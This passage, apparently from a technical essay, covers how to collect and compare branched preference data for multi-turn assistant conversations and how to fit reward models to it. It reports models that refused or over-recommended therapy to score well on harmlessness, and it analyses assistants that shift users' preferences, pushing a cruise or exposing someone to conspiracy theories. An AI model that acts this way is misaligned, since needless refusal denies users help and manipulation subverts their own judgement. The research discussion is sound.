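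An alternative is to let the user decide when to stop, as in the role-played sessions, where the simulated client could end the conversation after a goodbye. Those sessions had a limit of 30 exchanges as a precaution, but only 0.1% reached it. Branches built this way differ in length but are complete.

### Which branch becomes the next prefix

Anthropic's workers always continued from the reply they had chosen, so that reply became part of the prefix for the next comparison. When workers chose the more helpful reply, the conversations therefore tended to improve. When red-teaming, or trying to provoke harmful behaviour, they chose the more harmful reply, so the conversations tended to get worse.

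This effect can be strong. Suppose each reply is equally likely to be good or bad, whatever came before. A worker who always continues from the better of two replies adds a good one 75% of the time, so after three turns, 42% of the prefixes contain only good replies. If the worker always continues from the worse reply, only 1.6% do.

Bai and colleagues believe that this caused trouble in training. Earlier in the project, many of their models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had trained too much on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness. Models could easily learn to score high on harmlessness by simply refusing. A better response would explain what was wrong with the request and perhaps try to talk the user out of it, which the researchers call acting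 as a "hostage negotiator". But models could learn almost nothing about this from later turns of the red-teaming data, because by then the conversations had followed the more harmful replies.

They partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and they recommended that others have workers choose the best reply in red-teaming conversations too. They hadn't yet collected data that way, so the explanation is plausible but untested. One practical difficulty is that workers in early versions of the experiment sometimes got confused when they had to both provoke harmful behaviour and pick the least harmful reply, which led to errors in the data.

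The problem probably came from the choice of the next prefix rather than from the label, since marking the more harmful of two replies also identifies the less harmful one. A developer can choose the prefix separately. The worker could mark the more harmful reply while the software continued from either one at random. Some conversations would then show where a failure leads, which was the purpose of Anthropic's original setup, and others would show what a good assistant does when the user keeps pushing.

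Always continuing from the better reply also leaves a gap in the data. If the clarifying question is preferred at the first turn of every trip conversation, the data never show an assistant recovering after it guesses the wrong dates. Kim and colleagues continue from the higher-scoring reply at every turn, and Sparrow's self-play kept only replies above a minimum score. The gap matters little if the finished model rarely makes such mistakes, because its conversations will then look like the training data. A weaker model would benefit from practice at repairing its mistakes.

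### What it costs

A tree avoids this selection by continuing every reply, but it grows quickly. With *N* replies at each of *T* assistant turns, and one user message after each reply, a full tree has $N^T$ finished conversations. The number of assistant replies is

$$N + N^2 + \dots + N^T = \frac{N^{T+1} - N}{N - 1}.$$

Continuing only the chosen reply takes *NT* replies. A third plan is to pick one branch point *t* in each conversation and complete all *N* branches from there, which takes $(t-1) + N(T-t+1)$ replies. The table compares the plans for two replies and eight assistant turns, with *t* picked at random in the third plan.

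| Plan | Assistant replies | Finished conversations | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tree | 510 | 256 | 255 |
| Continue the chosen reply only | 16 | 1 | 8 |
| One branch point, both branches completed | 12.5 on average | 2 | 1 |

With three replies per turn, the full tree would need 9,840 replies and have 6,561 endings.

The full tree needs two replies per comparison, the same as continuing only the chosen reply, and it also shows how every branch ends. But all 255 comparisons come from one user's request, 128 of them concern the last turn, and only one concerns the first. For the same 510 replies, a developer could run about 40 conversations with different users, each with one branch point, and get about five comparisons at every turn. Each comparison would rest on a single pair of endings, which in the trip example gives the wrong answer one time in five, while the full tree would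 have 128 endings on each side of its first comparison. The 40 conversations are usually better for training a model for many kinds of users, since errors from luck average out across them. The tree makes more sense when the developer needs a reliable answer about one particular prefix.

Branching at only a few turns is a compromise. Each of Long and colleagues' trees contains 81 conversations, all 17 messages long. Because the conversations share their beginnings, a tree takes 469 messages, counting both sides, instead of the 1,377 that 81 separate conversations would need. The AI judge still has to score 204 coach replies per tree, or 612 per round, to produce those 50 to 70 pairs.

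Kim and colleagues are among the few who report a price. A five-turn conversation cost them $0.189, or just under four cents per comparison. They list $0.127 for working out the user's wishes and $0.056 for judging replies and writing the user's messages, which add up to slightly less than the total. Most of the money goes on working out the user's wishes, so more branches with the same user would be fairly cheap. Continuing the conversation from the losing reply at every turn would add ten turns. For a fair comparison, each added turn should also offer a choice between two replies, as turns in the winning branch do. At about 1.1 cents a turn, the price would rise to roughly $0.30, not counting any extra charge for the assistant's own replies.

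## Checking that two branches can be compared

A pair of branches is useful only if the difference between their final scores comes from the replies that opened them. The developer is estimating a causal effect, and Wu and colleagues describe their method in causal terms, as choosing a reply and then sampling what follows. They contrast it with methods that learn correlations from finished conversations, and they count REFUEL, the method in *Regressing the Relative Future*, among those. This is somewhat unfair, since Gao and colleagues also return to one prefix and try two replies from it. With either method, the comparison is causal only if the developer holds everything else equal, which requires meeting seven conditions.

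| Condition | Sign of failure | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Identical prefix, hidden parts included | The model's complete inputs differ at the branch point | Restore both branches from one snapshot |
| Same user, same goal | The user asks for different things for no reason in the conversation | Fix one goal for both branches, or assign replies to people at random |
| Same policy continues both | The ranking flips when two models swap branches | Use one model with one set of settings |
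| Same stopping rule | One branch reaches the turn limit more often | Raise the limit until rankings settle |
| User turns react to the reply | The user's messages would fit either branch | Write each user turn after the reply it answers |
| Independent draws, and enough of them | Repeating the draws changes the ranking | Complete several pairs and keep every result |
| One standard of judgement | Scores depend on who judged which branch | Give both branches to the same judge, unlabelled |

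One test catches several of these failures at once. The developer sends the *same* reply in both branches, completes them as usual and repeats this many times. The averages should be equal, so a lasting gap means the branches differ in some way besides the reply. The test can't detect faults that both branches share, such as a simulated user who is too patient.

### The same starting point

Restoring the text of a prefix is enough only if the text contains everything that affects the next reply. But an assistant may also read hidden instructions, search results and stored notes about the user.

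*Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested how such notes affect models' answers on 20 choices that depend on the user's own priorities, such as term or whole life insurance, where a good assistant lays out the trade-off. With neutral notes in memory, the models decided for the user in at most 3% of answers. After the researchers planted a preference that the user couldn't see, DeepSeek named an option without explaining the trade-off in 95% of answers, Gemini in 80% and GLM in 38%, while two other models hardly changed. Even a stored preference for short answers had this effect in about a third of DeepSeek's and Gemini's answers.

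If only one branch of the trip conversation contained such a note, the assistant in that branch might commit to a plan while the assistant in the other branch weighed the options. The visible transcripts would be identical up to the branch point, so the developer has to compare the complete inputs.

People can't be restored from a snapshot, so someone who has already been through the itinerary branch brings what they learned to the question branch. The usual solution is a randomised experiment, in which each person chats up to the branch point and the software then picks one of the two replies at random. Comparing averages over many people shows the difference between the replies, which can't be observed in any one person.

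Matching histories exactly at every turn requires the full tree of conversations, which grows exponentially with the number of turns. *MICA* (2026), a training method for emotional-support conversations, avoids exact matching for this reason. It combines normalised scores for the immediate reply with normalised returns from the rest of the conversation. This takes much less computation, but it compares replies with different histories, so some of the difference in their scores may come from the histories.

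### The same user with the same goal

In the trip example, the itinerary suits the user with probability 0.3, which gives Q(A) = 4.5 against 6.8 for the question. Now suppose branch A happens to draw an easy user, whom the itinerary satisfies with probability 0.9. Then

$$Q(A) = 0.9 \times 8 + 0.1 \times 3 = 7.5,$$

and the itinerary appears to be the better reply.

The 7.5 is a correct value for that user. Suppose a quarter of travellers are this easy to satisfy, the itinerary satisfies the rest with probability 0.1, so that the average is still 0.3, and both kinds respond to the question in the same way. With the same traveller in both branches, the itinerary is worth 0.7 more than the question for the easy travellers and 3.3 less for the others. The average advantage of asking is 0.75 × 3.3 − 0.25 × 0.7 = 2.3, as before. The assistant can't tell at the first turn which kind of traveller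 it has, so it should ask. A developer who gave the easy travellers to branch A and a typical mix to branch B would conclude that it shouldn't.

It is easy to give simulated users the same goal in both branches, but they don't always keep to it. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025) reports that current simulators struggle to stay with their goals over many turns, and proposes explicitly tracking the user's progress towards the goal. In *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, an AI judge found that about 28% of a simulator's ordinary messages in an airline test missed the intended goal. If this happens equally often in both branches, it mostly adds noise. But a conversation that opens with a question tends to run longer, which gives the simulated traveller more chances to lose track of its goal involving Peru.

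Changing the model that plays the user can also shift the results. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) changed only the simulator on 115 customer-service tasks. The assistant succeeded on 67.0% of tasks with one version of Claude Sonnet as the customer and on 75.9% with a later version. A developer who used a different simulator for each branch could mistake such a gap for an effect of the reply.

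### The same policy and the same stopping rule

Suppose a strong model continues the itinerary branch and a weaker one continues the question branch. The weaker model gets the dates but makes a poor plan from them, so the good outcome scores 4 instead of 8. Q(B) falls to 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.6, and the ranking flips. The observed gap has two parts:

$$3.6 - 4.5 = \underbrace{(6.8 - 4.5)}_{\text{asking}} + \underbrace{(3.6 - 6.8)}_{\text{weaker model}} = 2.3 - 3.2 = -0.9.$$

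The damage from the weaker model is larger than the benefit of asking, and the final scores show only the total.

If the developer is training the weaker model, 3.6 is the value they need for the question branch, but the same model must also continue the itinerary branch. The opening replies can come from any source, since they are what the developer wants to compare. Wu and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4o as the assistant when they generated their offline training data, then trained a model with eight billion parameters on it. The continuation values in that data therefore reflect how GPT-4o continues a conversation, not how the smaller model would. In their online versions, the model being trained takes part in the simulated conversations, which removes the mismatch.

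Applying the same stopping rule to both branches can still favour one of them. If both trip conversations end after the assistant's first reply, branch A contains a plan and branch B contains only a question. If a conversation without a plan scores 2, branch A wins by 4.5 to 2.

Wu and colleagues give a real example in which a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user never requested. The other asks about the user's preferences. An AI judge of helpfulness preferred the code. Both replies scored zero on task success, since the code was wrong and the question hadn't produced any code yet. After two or three more simulated turns, the question scored far higher. The researchers chose this single case to illustrate their method, but it shows that which reply is rated better can depend on where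 the conversation stops.

Each branch should end when the user has what they came for or gives up, with a generous limit for conversations that do neither. Requiring equal lengths would be a mistake, because one conversation about a trip may need two turns and another five. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues assume equal lengths and a shared start, but they compare stretches of driving. Proper endings are also one of the conditions under which partial return and regret predict the same choices. The developer should check how often each branch reaches the limit, because an unfinished conversation may get a low score just for being unfinished.

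### Users who react

The continuation value of a question depends on the answer, so someone has to write the answer after reading the question. Suppose a developer saves money by replaying the user's messages from an old log. In the log, the assistant offered an itinerary and the user replied, "Great, can you add a cooking class?" If the software sends this message in the branch where the assistant asked for dates, the assistant never gets them, and the question gets no credit. Experiments that fix the user's questions in advance have the same problem.

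Simulators react, but not always as people would. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in a customer-service test, a role normally given to a language model. The simulators were more cooperative and gave more complete information early on. When the assistant made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly instead of complaining. On a 0-to-100 index of similarity to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

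This can bias the comparison even if the same simulator plays the user in both branches, because excessive patience helps a reply that asks the user for something more than it helps a reply that doesn't. As before, Q(B) = 2 + 6*p*, where *p* is the chance that the user answers the question. A simulator that always answers gives Q(B) = 8. If only 35% of real users answer, the true value is 4.1, and the itinerary is slightly better. The simulated comparison would then give the wrong winner, however many pairs the developer completed.

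The size of the error can also depend on who the real users are. Across tasks of different difficulty, Seshadri and colleagues found that the average gap between the assistant's success rates with simulated and human users was 11.7 percentage points for US participants who spoke Standard American English and 20.3 for those who spoke African American Vernacular English. Some gap was likely anyway, because the difficulty labels came from only five simulated runs per task, but both groups had the same labels. A developer should therefore replay a sample of branch points with people from the groups the assistant will serve, and check whether the rankings hold.

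### Independent draws, and enough of them

The developer should sample each continuation independently and must keep all of them. If the software treats abandoned conversations as technical errors and reruns them, all the question branch's scores of 2 disappear and its average rises from 6.8 to 8. The itinerary branch's average doesn't change, because its unhappy users stay to the end.

Each extra pair of branches reduces the influence of luck. In the trip example, the two scores have variances of 5.25 and 5.76, so the difference between two independent branches has a standard deviation of about 3.3, larger than the true gap of 2.3. With three continuations of each reply, the number Wu and colleagues use, the chance that the itinerary has the higher average falls only from 20% to 15%. With ten continuations, it falls to about 1.5%.

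The two branches of a pair don't have to be independent of each other. The expected difference is the same either way, but the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(X_B - X_A) = \mathrm{Var}(X_A) + \mathrm{Var}(X_B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_A, X_B),$$

where $X_A$ and $X_B$ are the two final scores. Anything that pushes both scores in the same direction therefore makes the comparison more precise. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), a general method for reinforcement learning, includes a version that starts several runs from one state and recommends using the same random numbers in each. In a chat, the same random numbers soon lose their effect, because the texts diverge. Sharing the user's goal and temperament probably helps more. If every traveller whom the itinerary suits would also have answered the question, the variance falls from 11.0 to 7.4, and the developer needs about a third fewer pairs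 for the same precision.

### One standard in both branches

Some judges give higher ratings than others. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's overall ratings of the assistant were higher than people's by 18% of the scale. On a ten-point scale, that is 1.8 points, most of the 2.3-point difference in the trip example. A developer who used people to judge one branch and GPT-5.1 to judge the other could create or erase a 1.8-point difference between the branches.

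The standard can also change even when the judge stays the same. The AI judge that Long and colleagues use for health coaching first decides whether the client is engaged, ambivalent, resistant, emotional or just giving information, and then scores the coach's next reply by the rules for that state. The rules reasonably differ, because encouraging a plan may be right for an engaged client and premature for an upset one. But if two coaching replies put the client in different states, the judge will score the coach's next replies by different rules. The developer should check that equally skilful replies can earn equal scores in every state.

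### When a branch changes what the user wants

Suppose a traveller asks for a cheap walking holiday. In one branch, the assistant plans that holiday. In the other, the assistant praises cruises until the traveller wants one, then plans a cruise. The table gives invented scores out of 10.

| Whose standard | Walking branch | Cruise branch |
|---|---|---|
| The user before either branch | 7 | 3 |
| The user after the walking branch | 7 | 3 |
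| The user after the cruise branch | 4 | 9 |

If users rate only their own conversation, the cruise wins 9 to 7. The scores come from different rows, so they don't share a standard. Comparing scores within one row would be consistent, but the winner depends on the row. Completing more branches would make the scores more precise without showing which row to use.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, provide a formal framework for this problem. A person's reward function depends on a cognitive state θ, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects their judgement, and the assistant's actions can change θ. The standards in question are then

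$$\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}), \qquad \sum_t R_{\theta_H}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}), \qquad \sum_t R_{\theta^*}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}),$$

where $a_t$ is the assistant's action at turn *t*, $\theta_0$ is the user's state at the start, $\theta_H$ the state at the end, and $\theta^*$ a standard that someone else has chosen. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by the standard of every state the person could reach.

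A developer can look for such cases by asking users what they want at the branch point and again at the end of each branch. A change within one branch is weak evidence of influence, because people also change their minds on their own. If what users want differs between the ends of the two branches, that is better evidence that the replies mattered. This comparison still misses cases where both branches push the user equally far in the same direction. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which examines how people's moral preferences shift over time, argues that an AI system should follow some of these shifts and ignore others, depending on what caused them.

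**The user before** the conversation is the person who asked for help, and their standard gives the assistant no credit for making them easier to please. In the table, it protects the walker from being sold a cruise. But it also preserves whatever the user got wrong. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a client who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns, even if the client would later have come to question them. This standard also doesn't always prevent influence. In another of their examples, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. By his initial standard, the assistant should persuade him to become a poet and to remain one.

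A user at the end of a conversation has seen where it led and may have thought harder about what they want. Someone who learns halfway through that they can't stand crowds can judge the final plan better than they could at the start. But the assistant can influence the person who judges it. Carroll and colleagues call judging by the user's later preferences a "carte blanche" for influence, since it ignores every objection the user had beforehand. They consider ordinary RLHF close to this standard, because raters judge replies after reading them, and see flattery and concealment by chatbots as possible results. Researchers who ask users to rate a finished branch adopt the same standard, often without deciding to.

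Rating each turn by the user's standard at that moment can reward an assistant for changing that standard. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an assistant can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. The first exposure scores -100 by his standard at the time, but it makes him a believer, and each later exposure scores 100, so the total is positive from the third exposure onwards. They also prove a general version for simplified cases in which the person can't change back. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, the change is optimal over a long enough horizon.

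Completing branches before comparing them creates a problem, because judging longer conversations favors patient persuasion as well as patient clarifying questions, since both take several turns to work. Shortening the conversations doesn't solve this, because clickbait works immediately and the loss of trust shows only over a longer period.

**An outsider** who took part in neither conversation can apply one standard to both and check facts that the user took on trust. But the developer has to choose the outsider and the standard, and this choice is as open to dispute as the ones it replaces. An outsider who finds walking holidays dull may side with the cruise, and one who distrusts cruises may overrule a traveller who sincerely enjoys them. A persuasive transcript can also mislead an outsider.

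Carroll and colleagues propose acting only when every standard the person could come to hold rates the result at least as highly as doing nothing. They acknowledge that often only doing nothing will pass this test. Kanwal and Tran (2026) make the same criticism in *Constructive Alignment* and suggest combining several limits. The user should endorse the outcome in retrospect, within some tolerance, and the system should shift the user's preferences and beliefs only by a limited amount. The first limit alone would allow the cruise, since the persuaded traveller is delighted, so preventing such cases depends mostly on the second. Kanwal and Tran sketch the mathematics but leave open how to set the limits.

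The formal structure may not be enough to separate good influence from bad. Suppose the assistant had pointed out that snow closes the walking route in May, instead of praising cruises. The table could contain the same numbers, but most people would now agree with the last row. Carroll and colleagues note that the mathematics in their own examples can also describe a welcome change if the story is different.

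The developer can partly solve this problem by restoring a simulated user to the branch point, giving it the verified facts from both branches, and having it judge both conversations. The traveller then learns about the snow without hearing the sales talk. This separates information from persuasion fairly well, but the developer must still decide how to treat tastes that have changed through experience. With real people, the nearest equivalent is to have them write down what they want before the conversation, then give those notes and the facts to whoever compares the branches.

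A cautious developer might keep only the pairs for which the user's preferences before the conversation, the user's preferences after it and an outsider all favor the same branch. This caution does less harm here than in an assistant that must refuse to act, because discarding a pair loses only one training example. However, it discards the pairs that could teach the model not to push cruises on people who want to walk. To discourage that, the developer has to count the pushing itself as a fault, whatever the user thinks afterwards. Some people would welcome this. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that tries to influence users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions.

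## Fitting a score for whole conversations

Once the developer has chosen which pairs to keep, the judgements have to become numbers. A reward model for whole conversations gives each finished conversation one score, and training uses the same Bradley–Terry loss as for single replies, with finished branches in their place. If raters preferred branch $h_w$ to branch $h_l$ after prefix *s*, the loss is

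$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(s,h_w) - r(s,h_l)\big).$$

Fitting a score assumes that a score can represent the raters' preferences, which is false if they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Even if the assumption holds, the scores can mislead, because comparing conversations that share a beginning doesn't show how they compare with conversations that began differently. Luck can also make the difference between two replies look smaller than it is.

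### The constant that cancels

Add any amount *c*(*s*) to the score of every branch of prefix *s*. The difference inside the loss becomes

$$\big[r(s,h_w) + c(s)\big] - \big[r(s,h_l) + c(s)\big] = r(s,h_w) - r(s,h_l),$$

so the loss stays the same, and no number of comparisons within that prefix can reveal *c*(*s*). Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, proves this for single replies and concludes that a reward model's zero point is arbitrary for each prompt.

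Suppose one user wants a weekend away and another wants a three-month tour of six countries. The developer completes two branches for each user, and the branches' true scores are as follows.

| Request | Better branch | Worse branch | Chance that a rater prefers the better branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekend away | 8 | 3 | 0.993 |
| Three-month tour | 2 | −3 | 0.993 |

Both weekend conversations went better than either tour conversation, but the comparisons within each request look identical. A reward model that scored the tour branches 108 and 103 would fit those comparisons just as well.

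Comparing one conversation from each request determines how the two requests' scores relate. If raters compare the worse weekend conversation, which scores 3, with the better tour conversation, which scores 2, they choose the weekend conversation with probability σ(1), or 0.731. A developer who observes that rate can infer that the weekend conversation scores 1 point higher. The four scores must then be 8, 3, 2 and −3, apart from a constant added to all of them.

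However, a single pair needs more than one vote. If only one rater votes and chooses the weekend conversation, the best-fitting lead is infinite, because raising the lead always improves the fit. With 100 votes on the pair, the estimated lead has a standard error of about 0.23.

The developer's choice of pair also matters. The best weekend conversation leads the worst tour conversation by 11, and 100 raters would almost certainly all prefer it. They would usually all prefer it even if the lead were only 7, so the developer couldn't tell from their votes whether the lead was 7 or 11. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) show in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a small error in the estimated preference probability *p* produces an error in the lead roughly 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) times as large. This factor is about 5 when *p* is 0.731 and about 150 when it is 0.993. The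 researchers conclude that raters should compare items whose scores are fairly close.

*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of what makes preference data useful for DPO, provides some practical support for this. An AI judge scored replies from 0 to 9. Models trained on pairs whose scores differed by 2 or 3 averaged 1.3 points higher across benchmarks than models trained on pairs that differed by 1, and 5.4 points higher than models trained on pairs that differed by at least 4.

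The comparisons can be drawn as a graph in which each finished conversation is a dot, and a line joins two dots if raters have compared them often enough to estimate the lead. Leads add up along the lines, so within a connected group, choosing one score determines all the others. No line runs between separate groups, so the comparisons fix the scores only up to one constant for each group. Joining *k* groups takes at least *k* − 1 further pairs.

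Branches of a single tree can form separate groups. If raters compare only endings that share the first six turns, each six-turn beginning forms its own group with its own constant. Comparing endings that diverged at earlier branch points joins these groups.

Sun and colleagues point out that an ordinary preference dataset of *N* replies usually has *N*/2 comparisons. Each reply appears in only one comparison, so no pair is connected to any other. By contrast, Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of competing models, had 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models when Sun and colleagues wrote.

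Reward models still work because a neural network doesn't learn a separate score for each text. It applies what it learned from one pair to similar text elsewhere. The network also sets a constant for each prefix this way, but those constants may depend more on its design and training than on the raters' choices. Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, a network's scores approach the true ones up to a single additive constant. But their bound applies to pairs drawn the same way as the training pairs. If the two texts in every training pair share a prefix, the bound covers score differences between texts with the same prefix, but not between texts with different prefixes.

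### When the constant matters

The constant makes no difference to a developer who wants the best reply at a given point. With scores of 8 and 3 or of 108 and 103, the same branch wins by the same margin. It also drops out of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. For a prompt *x*, Zhao derives the best policy as

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}.$$

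Adding *c*(*x*) to every reward multiplies the top and the bottom by the same factor, $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, and the probabilities stay the same.

That result takes the prompt as given, but in a conversation the assistant's earlier replies help determine the later prefixes. Suppose raters have compared branches only from the assistant's third turn, some after an itinerary and some after a clarifying question. The scores for conversations that began with an itinerary then include different arbitrary constants from the scores for those that began with a question, so a developer can't use them to decide which opening reply is better. Comparing completed branches from the first turn makes the two sets of scores comparable.

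Ranking whole conversations also needs a common scale. Without one, a developer who looks for yesterday's hundred worst conversations may instead find the hundred whose prefixes happened to get the lowest constants.

Monitoring has the same problem. If the travel assistant's average score falls from 5 to 4 in a week, the assistant may have become worse, or more users may have asked for three-month tours. Without comparisons across prefixes, the network may also be giving low constants to some new kind of request. Bridging comparisons can rule that out, but to separate the other two explanations, the developer still has to test the old and new assistants on the same requests.

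Some developers also use scores to filter training data. He et al. found that pairs whose better reply scored 8 or more produced much better models than pairs whose better reply scored 6 or less, with an average difference of 9.35 points. This filter would be meaningless if each prompt's scores had their own zero point. They could use it because their AI judge rated each reply on a fixed scale instead of comparing two replies. Ratings are another way to get a common scale, but they depend on the judge using that scale in the same way for conversations about a weekend away and a three-month tour.

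Scores aren't probabilities, even when they share a common scale. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a single Bradley–Terry score can't be read as the chance that a response is correct, and that routing requests or blocking unsafe ones requires an extra calibration step. To calibrate conversation scores, the developer could have people mark a few hundred conversations as acceptable or unacceptable, then estimate how the chance of "acceptable" rises with the score.

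### Comparing conversations that began differently

Another reason Sun and colleagues recommend comparisons across prompts is that they can make the labels more accurate. In their example, the scores of replies to one prompt follow a normal distribution, and raters choose the better of two replies more reliably when the gap between their scores is larger. At one level of rater skill and variety among replies, raters choose correctly 67.5% of the time when both replies are to the same prompt. If the average quality of replies also varies from prompt to prompt, by as much as replies to a single prompt do, comparing replies to different prompts doubles the variance of the gap and raises accuracy to 72.5%. They prove that, for a broad family of score distributions, comparisons across prompts are on average at least as accurate as comparisons within one prompt.

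Some of this extra accuracy, however, comes from asking raters easier questions. A rater who compares a weekend conversation with a tour conversation will often be right that the weekend one went better, but the difference may be due more to the difficulty of the requests than to the assistant's skill. A shared prefix removes that influence.

Their experiments suggest that comparisons across prompts are still useful. Six language models wrote replies to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. An existing reward model, with errors added, served as the rater and made 40,000 comparisons either within or across prompts. Reward models trained on these choices then picked the best of 500 replies to each test prompt, and the existing reward model graded the picks. Training on comparisons across prompts led to better picks than training on comparisons within prompts.

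To find out why, Sun and colleagues ranked ten replies to each prompt and built one dataset from the two in the middle and another from the best and the worst. The middle replies were much alike, and comparing them within a prompt often failed to produce a useful reward model, while comparing across prompts helped a great deal. Comparing across prompts had a smaller advantage with the best and worst replies. Randomly chosen pairs were about as close in score as the middle ones, so ordinary datasets may well have the same problem, as may branches from a single policy late in training.

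The evidence is weaker for dialogue, since no people took part and the comparisons were between single replies. The simulated rater looked up two scores, so comparing across prompts was no harder for it than comparing within one. A person would have to decide whether a travel plan served one user better than a bug fix served another. The test also used each reward model to choose among replies to the same prompt, where the constant cancels. So it shows that comparisons across prompts can help in choosing a reply, but not that they make scores from different conversations correctly comparable.

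A developer can make the judgements easier by choosing bridging pairs from similar requests. Raters could compare a weekend in Lisbon with a weekend in Porto, then the Porto weekend with a week in Spain, and so on up to the three-month tour. But errors accumulate along the chain. With 100 votes on each link, the standard error grows from about 0.23 for one link to about 0.7 for ten. Keeping some bridging pairs out of training is also worthwhile, to check whether the reward model predicts them as well as it predicts pairs within a prefix.

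Sun and colleagues also tested a plain classifier in place of the Bradley–Terry loss, but it would make this problem worse. The classifier takes one item at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison, and the developer converts the predicted chance of winning into a score. In their simulations it usually did better than Bradley–Terry, except when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. But the method relies on opponents chosen at random. If raters compare branches only within a prefix, the weekend conversation worth 3 nearly always loses and the tour conversation worth 2 nearly always wins, so the classifier learns to rank the tour conversation higher, whereas Bradley–Terry leaves their order undetermined.

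### How luck shrinks the gap

The other problem arises when the developer uses judgements of completed branches to train a model that receives only the reply at the branch point. A developer might do this because they want to know which reply to send, and a short input takes less compute to process than a whole conversation.

In the original trip example, the question is on average 2.3 points better than the itinerary. Suppose raters compare completed branches, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. If the two branches run independently, there are four possible pairs.

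| Itinerary branch | Question branch | Chance of this pair | Chance that a rater prefers the question branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 0.24 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.56 | 0.993 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.269 |

Weighting the last column by the chance of each pair shows that the question branch wins about 71% of the time. A model that sees only the two replies can't tell the four cases apart, so the best it can do is predict 71% every time. The gap that gives this prediction is

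$$\ln\frac{0.714}{0.286} \approx 0.92,$$

which is well short of 2.3. Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because 0.92 is the value the estimate converges to.

The error comes from the order of two steps. The developer wants the average of the gap $X_B - X_A$ between the two final scores. The model instead averages the win probabilities and then inverts the logistic function:

$$\sigma^{-1}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(X_B - X_A)\big]\Big) \neq \mathbb{E}\big[X_B - X_A\big].$$

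The logistic function is nearly flat at both ends, so a lead of 5 counts for little more than a lead of 3. Put another way, a model given only the replies has to treat luck as disagreement among the raters, and frequent disagreement makes the gap look small.

Less consistent raters would reduce the shrinkage. If every score were a tenth as large, raters would disagree much more often. The true gap would then be 0.23 and the fitted gap 0.226, which are close because the logistic function is almost straight over such a small range.

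With a gap of 0.92, the question still scores higher, so a developer who only wants to know which reply is better gets the right answer. The size of the gap matters when the scores are used in training. If the reference model sends each reply half the time and β is 1, the policy from Zhao's formula asks the question 91% of the time with a gap of 2.3, but only 71% of the time with a gap of 0.92.

Lowering β would correct this at the first turn but overcorrect at later turns, where gaps shrink less because less can happen after the reply. If two final replies differ by 2.3, the fitted gap is the full 2.3, because nothing follows them. The model would then treat the choice at the last turn as two and a half times as important as the choice at the first, although both are worth the same. This error is unfortunate because early decisions are the main reason for completing branches.

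Luck can even reverse the order of two replies. Suppose a safe reply always leads to a final score of 5, while a risky one leads to 7 with probability 0.6 and to 0 with probability 0.4. The risky reply averages only 4.2, but it wins 53% of the comparisons because a 5-point loss counts the same as a 1-point loss. The fitted model therefore scores the risky reply 0.12 higher, although its average final score is 0.8 lower.

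The solution is to fit the reward model first and average its scores afterwards. A reward model given finished conversations can learn that the four kinds of trip conversation are worth 8, 3, 8 and 2, up to a shared constant. The developer then averages the scores of the branches that began with each reply, which gives 4.5 and 6.8, and subtracts the first average from the second. This recovers the difference of 2.3, as long as the reward model scores finished conversations accurately.

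### Learning to judge whole conversations

Few datasets contain the human judgements that such a reward model needs. *INTERMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025) provides them for conversations that mix text and images. AI models started from 15,604 opening questions and wrote both the users' follow-up questions and the assistant's answers. Keeping one to three questions and two to four answers at each turn turned the conversations into trees. Thirty full-time annotators then judged individual turns on four qualities, such as whether the text fit the images, and whole conversations on five, such as whether the assistant completed the task. This produced 32,459 sets of human preference annotations.

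Chen and colleagues trained reward models in two ways. In both losses below, *w* marks the preferred item and *l* the rejected one:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{\text{prefix}} &= -\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(r(z, y^w) - r(z, y^l)\big) \\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{chain}} &= -\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(r(x_1, h^w) - r(x_1, h^l)\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The prefix loss compares two replies *y* that follow the same history *z*, so it determines the score only up to a constant for each history. The chain loss compares two whole conversations *h* that share only the opening question $x_1$, so it determines the score up to a constant for each opening question. It also avoids the shrunken gap, because the model's input is the whole conversation.

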